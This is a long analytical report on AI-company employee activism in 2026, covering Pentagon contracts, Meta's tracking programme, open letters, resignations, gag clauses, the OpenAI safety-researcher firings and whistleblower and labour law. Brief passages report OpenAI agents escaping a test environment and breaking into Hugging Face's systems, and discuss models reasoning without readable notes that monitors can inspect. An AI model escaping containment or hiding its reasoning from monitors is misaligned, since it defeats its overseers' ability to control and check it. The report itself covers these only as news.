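In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI developers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not have ruled out mass surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that analysing this data with AI would in practice be mass surveillance. The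 Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Staff at the two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the same two uses. If the companies refused together, the Pentagon could not buy a comparable model from a rival. Separately, over 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

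OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but many people doubted that it could enforce these limits. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff probably had some influence on this, but it is hard to separate from the influence of departing customers.

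Some Google and OpenAI employees went further and, in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune called it an unusual show of solidarity between people at rival companies. Such a brief puts no direct pressure on the signatories' employers, but it may help protect the one developer that refused from being punished for refusing.

### Google's classified contract

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the signatories included over 20 directors and vice-presidents as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind. A third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

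Their demand was broader than the one in February because classified networks are not connected to the public internet, which prevents Google from seeing what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The company could negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons and never find out that someone had broken it. The signatories concluded that refusing all classified work was the only guarantee against such uses.

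The letter came very late. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 4:10 p.m. UTC that Monday. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If that meant Washington time, Google signed about four hours after the first report. The deal amended an existing contract. Some staff had objected well before then, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

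The contract permits any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the statement places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that prevented the government from doing something lawful. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. The letter later gathered around 1,000 signatures, but Google gave no sign of reconsidering.

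### The Meta petition

Meta's response to the petition against its Model Capability Initiative changed several times. When the company announced the programme in April 2026, the most popular staff comment was a question about how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that "there is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", as Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports.

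In May, employees put up flyers that called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the US law that protects organising over working conditions, according to The Next Web (2026). In the petition, which forum user zeroonetwothree reposted as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, staff demanded that Meta stop collecting the data for AI training altogether and complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review.

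In June Meta offered the 30-minute pauses and let staff apply for exemptions. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that the memo announcing this said "we have heard your concerns" about personal data, battery life and control. But participation was still compulsory by default, and IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* notes that staff had no general right to opt out.

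Later that month, Meta discovered that the programme had exposed potentially sensitive data to other employees. The company paused it "while we investigate", a spokesperson said in University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended and mentioned both the protests and the leak, though this may be the same pause that began in June. It is fair to credit the petition with the short pauses and exemptions. The leak was the immediate cause of the halt, which came much closer to what staff had demanded, although their privacy warnings probably made it harder for Meta to dismiss the leak as minor.

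### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and legal tools for slowing AI development. A company that agreed to slow down would want to verify that its rivals were doing the same. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later.

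The signatories worried mainly about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several signatories were managers. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to the tools needed to do so.

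This support was easy to give because the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the option of one later. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which the statement had not asked for.

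The statement is therefore better seen as an attempt to solve a coordination problem than as a dispute between staff and employers. Staff at each company could see that people at the others, some of them very senior, shared their concern. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That is nearly a quarter, compared with a third for Google's April letter. The anonymous signatures suggest that signing can feel risky even when executives have signed too, though some people may simply have wanted to avoid publicity.

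### What separates success from failure

The usual explanation for Google's retreat in 2018, that little money was at stake, is only partly right. Google had expected $250 million a year, so it gave up more than the official $9 million. It was also competing for Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $10 billion and $8 billion, and a defence official had described its internal disagreements as "baggage", so it had some reason to reassure the Pentagon instead of its staff. However, Google was unlikely to win those contracts anyway because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that government agencies used.

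By 2026, refusing classified work would have cost Google much more than leaving Maven, which meant giving up a new line of business. The US defence budget for that year included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and Google had already made its Gemini models available to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work, so refusing could have damaged an existing business.

Government pressure is the clearest difference between the two periods. In 2018 Google could expect to lose some sales if it disappointed the Pentagon, but by 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon tell every military contractor to stop using a rival's products. In the bargaining model, such a punishment adds to K, the cost of conceding, and the staff cannot remove it. Nolan reports that Google could also point to the legal and business risks of refusing, and to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted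 similar terms. Their acceptance of these terms makes a letter less damaging to a company's reputation, because most of the alternatives have done the same.

Pressure was not decisive everywhere, since Anthropic refused despite it. Its managers and the staff who supported them held the same view, which may matter more than any letter. Executives at Google seem to have been more divided in 2018 than in 2026. Dean, who then led the company's AI work, had reservations about autonomous weapons during the Maven dispute. He criticised mass surveillance publicly in 2026, but Lovely says he was silent about the classified contract. Agreement from managers also makes "Pacing the Frontier" a poor measure of workers' leverage, because the chief executive's willingness to sign it does not show that staff could have made him accept something he opposed.

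The labour market is a less convincing explanation for the defeat in April. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers. That is true of software engineers in general, but many of the April signatories were AI researchers, whose skills were still scarce. Nolan also said that organising became harder after Maven because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and this explanation fits the April letter better. A Google DeepMind researcher similarly said that many colleagues did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly announced it. If they are right, the April letter attracted fewer people than the Maven letter partly because fewer people heard about it in time.

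Timing may have mattered as well. In 2018 the contract was due to expire, so Google could concede by not renewing it, without breaking an agreement. In 2026 staff were trying to stop a contract that managers were about to sign. Staff can probably win a limit more easily before negotiations start or when a contract comes up for renewal, but they would need to know the dates.

### Why the cases cannot prove cause

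These explanations are difficult to test because there is only one clear success and one clear failure to compare, both at Google. Between 2018 and 2026, the contracts became more valuable, the government became more willing to punish refusal, more rivals accepted the work, and Google restricted internal discussion. Any of these changes could explain the different outcomes.

A letter can also easily get credit for something that would have happened anyway. On 11 February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that an internal ethics review preceded the decision, although the company gave a different official reason. The withdrawal came about two weeks before the open letter with OpenAI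 staff. If the letter had come first, its supporters would have credited it with the withdrawal.

Staff may also have influenced decisions without writing anything. Managers who remember Maven might avoid a contract because they expect a protest, which would leave no protest to record. Collective Action in Tech, an archive of tech workers' protests, lists details such as the date, number of workers and issue for each action. It is useful for studying how people organise, but it can include only actions that became public, so it cannot show how often companies dropped a plan before anyone objected.

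A failed letter may still have later effects. Sum and colleagues cite research in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted whether tech workers later organised a union. The activism might have changed their minds, for example by showing them that managers could ignore a letter, or they might have joined a union anyway.

Comparing developers that faced the same demand within a few months of each other provides somewhat better evidence. Anthropic's leaders had refused the Pentagon's terms by late February 2026. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the action against Anthropic, after one letter from its staff, and Google accepted the terms in April despite two staff letters. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against domestic surveillance, unlike Google's. OpenAI also faced a larger backlash than Google, so pressure may have led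 to better terms. But OpenAI had announced its limits when it signed, before the boycott and Altman's apology. It has also published only part of the contract, so other clauses could weaken the guarantee.

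## Resignations and the freedom to speak

Workers who resign withhold their labor from the developer, unlike those who only sign a petition or open letter. How much pressure this creates depends on whether people leave together and whether they say why. A large group can threaten to leave unless the employer meets its demands. People who leave quietly make no demand and give no public reason. When one person resigns publicly, the developer loses only one employee, but that person can tell outsiders something they did not know.

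### The threat that restored Sam Altman

The most successful joint threat by AI workers reversed a decision by the board meant to restrain their company. In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to make AI benefit humanity, not to make money for investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal as a board member. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

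In the bargaining model, almost no work would have continued (r was close to zero) and the loss would have been permanent. The jobs at Microsoft made the threat credible. Many staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The board had little to gain by holding out, because staff who moved would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

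The two sides may not have disagreed about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. So the staff defeated a board that could have imposed safety constraints, but they did not overturn a particular constraint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI at the time, told Fortune (2024) that the company lost three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people.

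Staff who wanted a safety constraint would find this harder to repeat. They would need another employer willing to hire them all and accept the constraint, and a rival with that much money usually wants to train the most capable models itself. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company they presented as more careful. It is now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so their departure added another company to the race.

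### Quiet departures

Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also told Fortune that researchers had become reluctant to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was appropriate to publish. The public had to rely on a former colleague's guess about why people had left, which is the weakness of exit that Hirschman described.

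Departures may also make safety work easier to cut, because a team that has just lost its leader has nobody senior to defend it. Gizmodo lists several departures at OpenAI. Jan Leike left in May 2024 and his team dissolved. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left that October. The later Mission Alignment team disbanded in February 2026. OpenAI might have reorganised these teams anyway.

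Some public resignations are hardly more informative. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say specifically why he was leaving, so it is hard to see what Anthropic could have changed in response. Zoë Hitzig, by contrast, gave OpenAI a specific decision to defend when she resigned the same week. She explained in the New York Times that she had deep reservations about the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

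### Public resignations at Google DeepMind

At least three researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026 over the company's military work, though their reasons differed somewhat. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, resigned in June. According to Mint, he wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign the classified Pentagon contract, and that he could not in good conscience stay after it did. He objected partly because he could no longer trust what managers told him.

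Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left Google in October. He thought its oversight was too weak for military and classified settings, that the company could hardly monitor what customers did with its models there, and that the models were not robust enough for such use. Better models and a right to inspect how the Pentagon used them would in principle address much of this.

They would not satisfy Sofia Liguori, who resigned the same month. She had spent three years at DeepMind, where she used machine learning to route power more efficiently through electrical grids, and she objected to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. HR NEWS reports that she had considered leaving much earlier, but stayed for another year after a departing colleague put her in touch with union organisers. She helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office, and used sick leave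 and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. By the time she left, she thought staff should have gone on strike. She also argued that public attention to "rogue" AI lets managers avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now.

Google kept the contracts. According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, the company replied that it reviews public-sector work against its policies and AI principles and that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns. But the resignations won a concession about what former staff may say, because Liguori and Kirsch revealed that their contracts barred them from criticising Google.

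### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He wanted more coordination between developers and perhaps a temporary pause on improving their models.

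The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

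Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the executives' statements added to the surge of public attention that followed Coxon's post. In the same weeks, the companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

Coxon was not solely responsible for this. Staff at the same companies had published "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In late August, METR published its report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which Coxon described as a turning point for him. His resignation probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their views. But it seems to have attracted more attention than the July statement, which over a thousand staff signed while staying in their jobs. That statement had been public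 for six weeks without provoking such a strong public reaction.

Coxon was also hard to dismiss. He had left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, so his warnings did not fit the sceptics' common complaint that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. Anthropic's leaders already agreed with part of what he said, and his general call for a slower pace did not require them to give up a customer. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, were asking Google to abandon signed government contracts, and their colleagues were less united. Liguori said that military use was a "much more debated topic" inside DeepMind than autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, on which she saw broad agreement.

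### Whether to quit or stay

Coxon's resignation revived an argument about whether other worried employees should resign too. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed these employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), arguing that the companies' safety efforts were not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race. The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with this kind of advice in his post "Against SURA", and much of the debate that autumn was about his reply.

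Alexander uses "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that companies, countries and employees who take the danger seriously should stop developing advanced AI even if others continue. For employees, this means quitting, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander also supports an international pause but doubts that one will happen. Without a pause, Alexander thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the most careful companies staying ahead and using their lead to make very capable AI safe before others catch up. If the people who worry most have resigned, those companies will be less careful when it matters.

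Insiders can also do things outsiders cannot. Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His colleague Mikita Balesni discussed a proposal for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive. An outside researcher had already drafted a similar proposal, but it took an employee to bring the idea to the people who would decide. OpenAI dismissed both men in October, so an insider's influence may not last.

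The most familiar argument for staying, that the company would hire someone else, is weaker. It conflicts with Alexander's own claim, in a later post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI researchers have leverage because they are very hard to replace. If they are, a pre-training researcher like Coxon slows the company down by resigning, while a safety researcher who resigns makes its models less safe. People who make models more capable therefore have a weaker case for staying than people who test and monitor them. The first group can still make a different argument, that slowing one company only helps its rivals.

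Some employees try to stay at their company without contributing to the AI race. *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a company would usually sideline an employee who refused to work on capabilities, because firing them could create a martyr. A sidelined employee keeps a salary and some access to information but loses much of the influence they stayed for.

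Critics of Alexander also object that taking part is wrong whatever it achieves. Mowshowitz rejects the reasoning that a harmful act is acceptable because someone else would otherwise do it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that if everyone followed Alexander's rule, each company that believes itself to be the responsible one would accelerate to stay ahead of the others, and together they would produce the race they all fear. Buterin also thinks racing is a tactic that works equally well for good and bad people, and says Alexander used to argue against such tactics.

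Bengio worries that people cannot judge their own reasons for staying. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. An employee with a high salary and interesting work is in a similar position and should probably be suspicious of how convenient the case for staying is, although its convenience does not make it wrong.

The value of staying depends largely on how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Alexander thinks a really good version of his plan would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect a solution from a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, safety staff inside the companies can achieve little before the lead runs out and may as well warn the public. But a mass departure could waste the best chance available if Alexander is right. Mowshowitz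 is uncertain about this but expects that a moderate number of resignations would help whether or not a pause happens.

Resignations and inside influence can also reinforce each other, as in Hirschman's East German example. The LessWrong post argues that Coxon's departure was valuable partly because it prompted colleagues at a secretive company to say what they thought. Hubinger could confirm the warning only because he still worked there. This suggests that the tenth public resignation will matter less than the first, especially if nobody senior is left to agree with it.

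The two sides are closer in practice than the title "Against SURA" suggests. Alexander's later post is mainly about organising staff who stay, but it also recommends that people considering quitting first threaten to leave unless their demands are met, and that those who do leave speak out as loudly as Coxon did. It directs them to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice.

Making a model safer usually doesn't address the objections of employees who oppose military contracts, so their main reason to stay in their jobs is to organise, as Liguori did.

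### Agreements that keep leavers quiet

A resignation can warn the public only if the person is free to explain it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than a year's salary. Kokotajlo refused and estimated that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

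Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The clauses had probably deterred criticism until then without OpenAI carrying out the threat, because few people would risk most of their savings to find out whether it was serious.

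The following month, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six did not give their names. They wanted companies to end non-disparagement clauses about risk, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and support a culture that allowed open criticism. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

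Google DeepMind's London staff discovered in October 2026 that they had a similar problem. On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 and complained that it had no exemption for whistleblowing. He had already objected through a formal disclosure in September, without result. Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984".

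Google partly backed down in two steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said the company had removed the "post-termination aspect" of the clause from its terms for new hires.

| Group | What Google conceded | What remains |
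|---|---|---|
| New hires | No ban on criticism after they leave | The ban while they work at Google |
| Current staff with the old clause | An internal promise not to enforce it once they leave | The clause in their contracts, and the ban while they work at Google |
| Former staff with the old clause | The same internal promise | The clause in their agreements |

Staff wanted Google to amend existing contracts, but the company did not say whether it would. One employee told the Washington Post, according to NDTV, that an unenforceable clause could only intimidate people. Press reports up to 9 November mention no further change. A promise not to enforce the clause is still useful to someone deciding whether to speak, but a cautious employee may want it in writing from the company's lawyers, particularly if a later manager could disagree.

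The episode also shows the value of a public resignation. Kirsch's formal complaint achieved nothing in September, but Google responded within ten days of the BBC interview. The concession was a much smaller sacrifice for Google than losing a Pentagon contract would have been, which helps explain why staff won it but not the limit on military use.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. In his later post, Alexander says the accusations against them "seem to be false" and that OpenAI was most likely angry about a leak and made an example of people close to it. The public evidence does not establish this, but it raises doubts about OpenAI's account.

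The dispute grew out of a disagreement about chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Researchers read these notes to see what a model is trying to do. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worried that new designs would let models think for longer without writing anything down. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used such a design, and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source.

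According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the investigators suspected of passing on the information. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

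They also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although this was his job. Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email, which she says happened by mistake because OpenAI had ignored her request to remove her access.

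OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement, in which the leaders also said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

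OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish, for example because doing so would reveal the information it was trying to protect. But it has not said publicly what the three did, and it could have given them a private written explanation. The company has had such disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

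Even if OpenAI is telling the truth, the firings may discourage colleagues from speaking up, because they do not know which behaviour to avoid. Korbak said that some were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In an open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and state clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere, and regards clear rules on outside contact as an early test of whether it was.

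### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws can override a contract and make retaliation illegal, but only for certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, legal breaches, dangers to health or safety, and some other failures | The employer, a lawyer or a regulator; the public under stricter conditions |
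| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act from August 2026 | The employer or public authorities; the public under stricter conditions |
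| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, legal breaches and serious dangers to the public | Managers, regulators or Congress |

Section 43J of the UK act voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so DeepMind's clause can still restrict other statements. A protected disclosure must contain information, and the worker must reasonably believe that it shows one of the failures listed in the act and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Liguori's statement that Google's military work made her "ashamed" to work there is an opinion, so section 43J probably would not cover it. A worker who goes to the press must generally also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up.

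How the act treats catastrophic risk is less clear. Danger to anyone's health or safety in Britain or abroad counts, but the worker must reasonably believe that the danger exists or is likely. Balesni has said that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A tribunal could reasonably call that a danger, or it could decide that a forecast about future models is too speculative.

SB 53 was written with such risks in mind, and it bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the reports it protects. It defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model escaping its developer's control. But it protects only staff whose job covers safety incidents, which could exclude a pre-training researcher like Coxon. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting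 channel.

The three researchers from OpenAI might have a claim under SB 53 if they warned managers about a specific enough danger. They would first have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The different explanations they say they received could matter a great deal at that point. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would be harder to protect, because SB 53 does not list outside auditors as recipients.

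The EU directive covers more people and sometimes protects those who go public, for example when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. Workers cannot sign these rights away. However, the directive protects only reports of breaches of particular laws, and DeepMind's London staff work outside the EU.

These laws protect opponents of military contracts the least. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes. An engineer who thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is immoral has nothing to report under either law, so whether she can speak depends mainly on her agreements with her employer.

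In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more workers and would cover reports of dangers that break no existing law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. It would stop employers from making staff sign away these rights but would not protect someone who took their concerns straight to the press.

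## What labour law lets workers bargain and strike over

Whistleblower law protects people who report certain dangers, while labour law protects people who act together, mostly when the issue is their own jobs. In the United States, Britain and Germany, an employer can usually refuse to negotiate over demands about its business, such as not to train a particular model or not to sell to a particular customer. Workers have a better legal case when they ask for a change to their own terms of employment, such as a right to refuse certain projects.

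### Who can act together under US law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers in the United States. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and take other joint action for "mutual aid or protection", known as protected concerted activity. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven men who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, although no union represented them.

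Joint action needs some connection with employment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Eastex, a paper manufacturer in Texas, stopped staff from handing out a union newsletter on its property. It objected to one item that urged readers to write to legislators about a state law that weakened unions, and another that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. Eastex argued that Section 7 covered only disputes over matters that an employer could control.

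The Court disagreed and held that employees may support staff at other companies and appeal to legislators if they are trying to improve their position as employees. Eastex's own workers already earned more than the proposed minimum wage, but a higher minimum tends to raise negotiated wages as well.

However, the Court accepted that some activity would be too "purely political", or too remote from employment, for Section 7 to protect, and left the National Labor Relations Board to set the limit. The Court also suggested that Section 7 might not protect a strike even where it would protect a leaflet on the same subject. Section 7 probably protects an AI researcher who hands colleagues a leaflet supporting a whistleblower bill, but probably not one who strikes because the Pentagon might misuse a model.

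In 2004 the Board held that Section 7 did not protect nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building, because they had acted out of concern for the patients and not for themselves. The decision is a problem for people who organise around AI safety, since most of the people whom a safer model would protect do not work for the developer. Staff who complain about a danger to the public are therefore better protected by the law if they can also show how it affects their own work.

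Many of the most influential researchers have no Section 7 rights. The Act excludes supervisors, and the definition in the NLRB's *National Labor Relations Act* includes people with authority to hire, transfer, suspend, lay off or promote others. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* notes that a job title alone does not determine whether someone is a supervisor. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. In 1980 it ruled that Yeshiva University's professors were managers because they largely controlled the curriculum, grading and admission standards.

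Researchers' legal protection weakens as they gain more say over what a developer builds. US law would presumably exclude most of the directors and vice-presidents who signed Google's April 2026 letter from this protection. Directing 20 AI agents does not make an engineer a supervisor, though, because the agents are not employees.

### What a US employer must negotiate

A company with a recognised union must negotiate over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Most other lawful matters are permissive subjects, which either side may raise and the other may decline to discuss.

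The distinction comes from the Supreme Court's 1958 Borg-Warner decision. The company had refused to sign a contract unless employees agreed to vote on its final offer before any strike. The Court ruled that Borg-Warner could propose this clause but could not make the agreement depend on it. The same rule binds unions. A union may strike if a company rejects its wage claim, but a recognised union breaks the law if it strikes to force through a permissive clause. If both sides voluntarily agree to such a clause, it becomes an enforceable part of their contract.

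The U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) shows how much of a company's business falls outside the mandatory subjects. First National employed about 35 people to clean and maintain a nursing home. They voted for a union in March 1977. That summer, First National and the nursing home disputed the company's fee, which had dropped from $500 to $250 a week. First National cancelled the contract, gave the workers three days' notice and refused to discuss the decision with the union.

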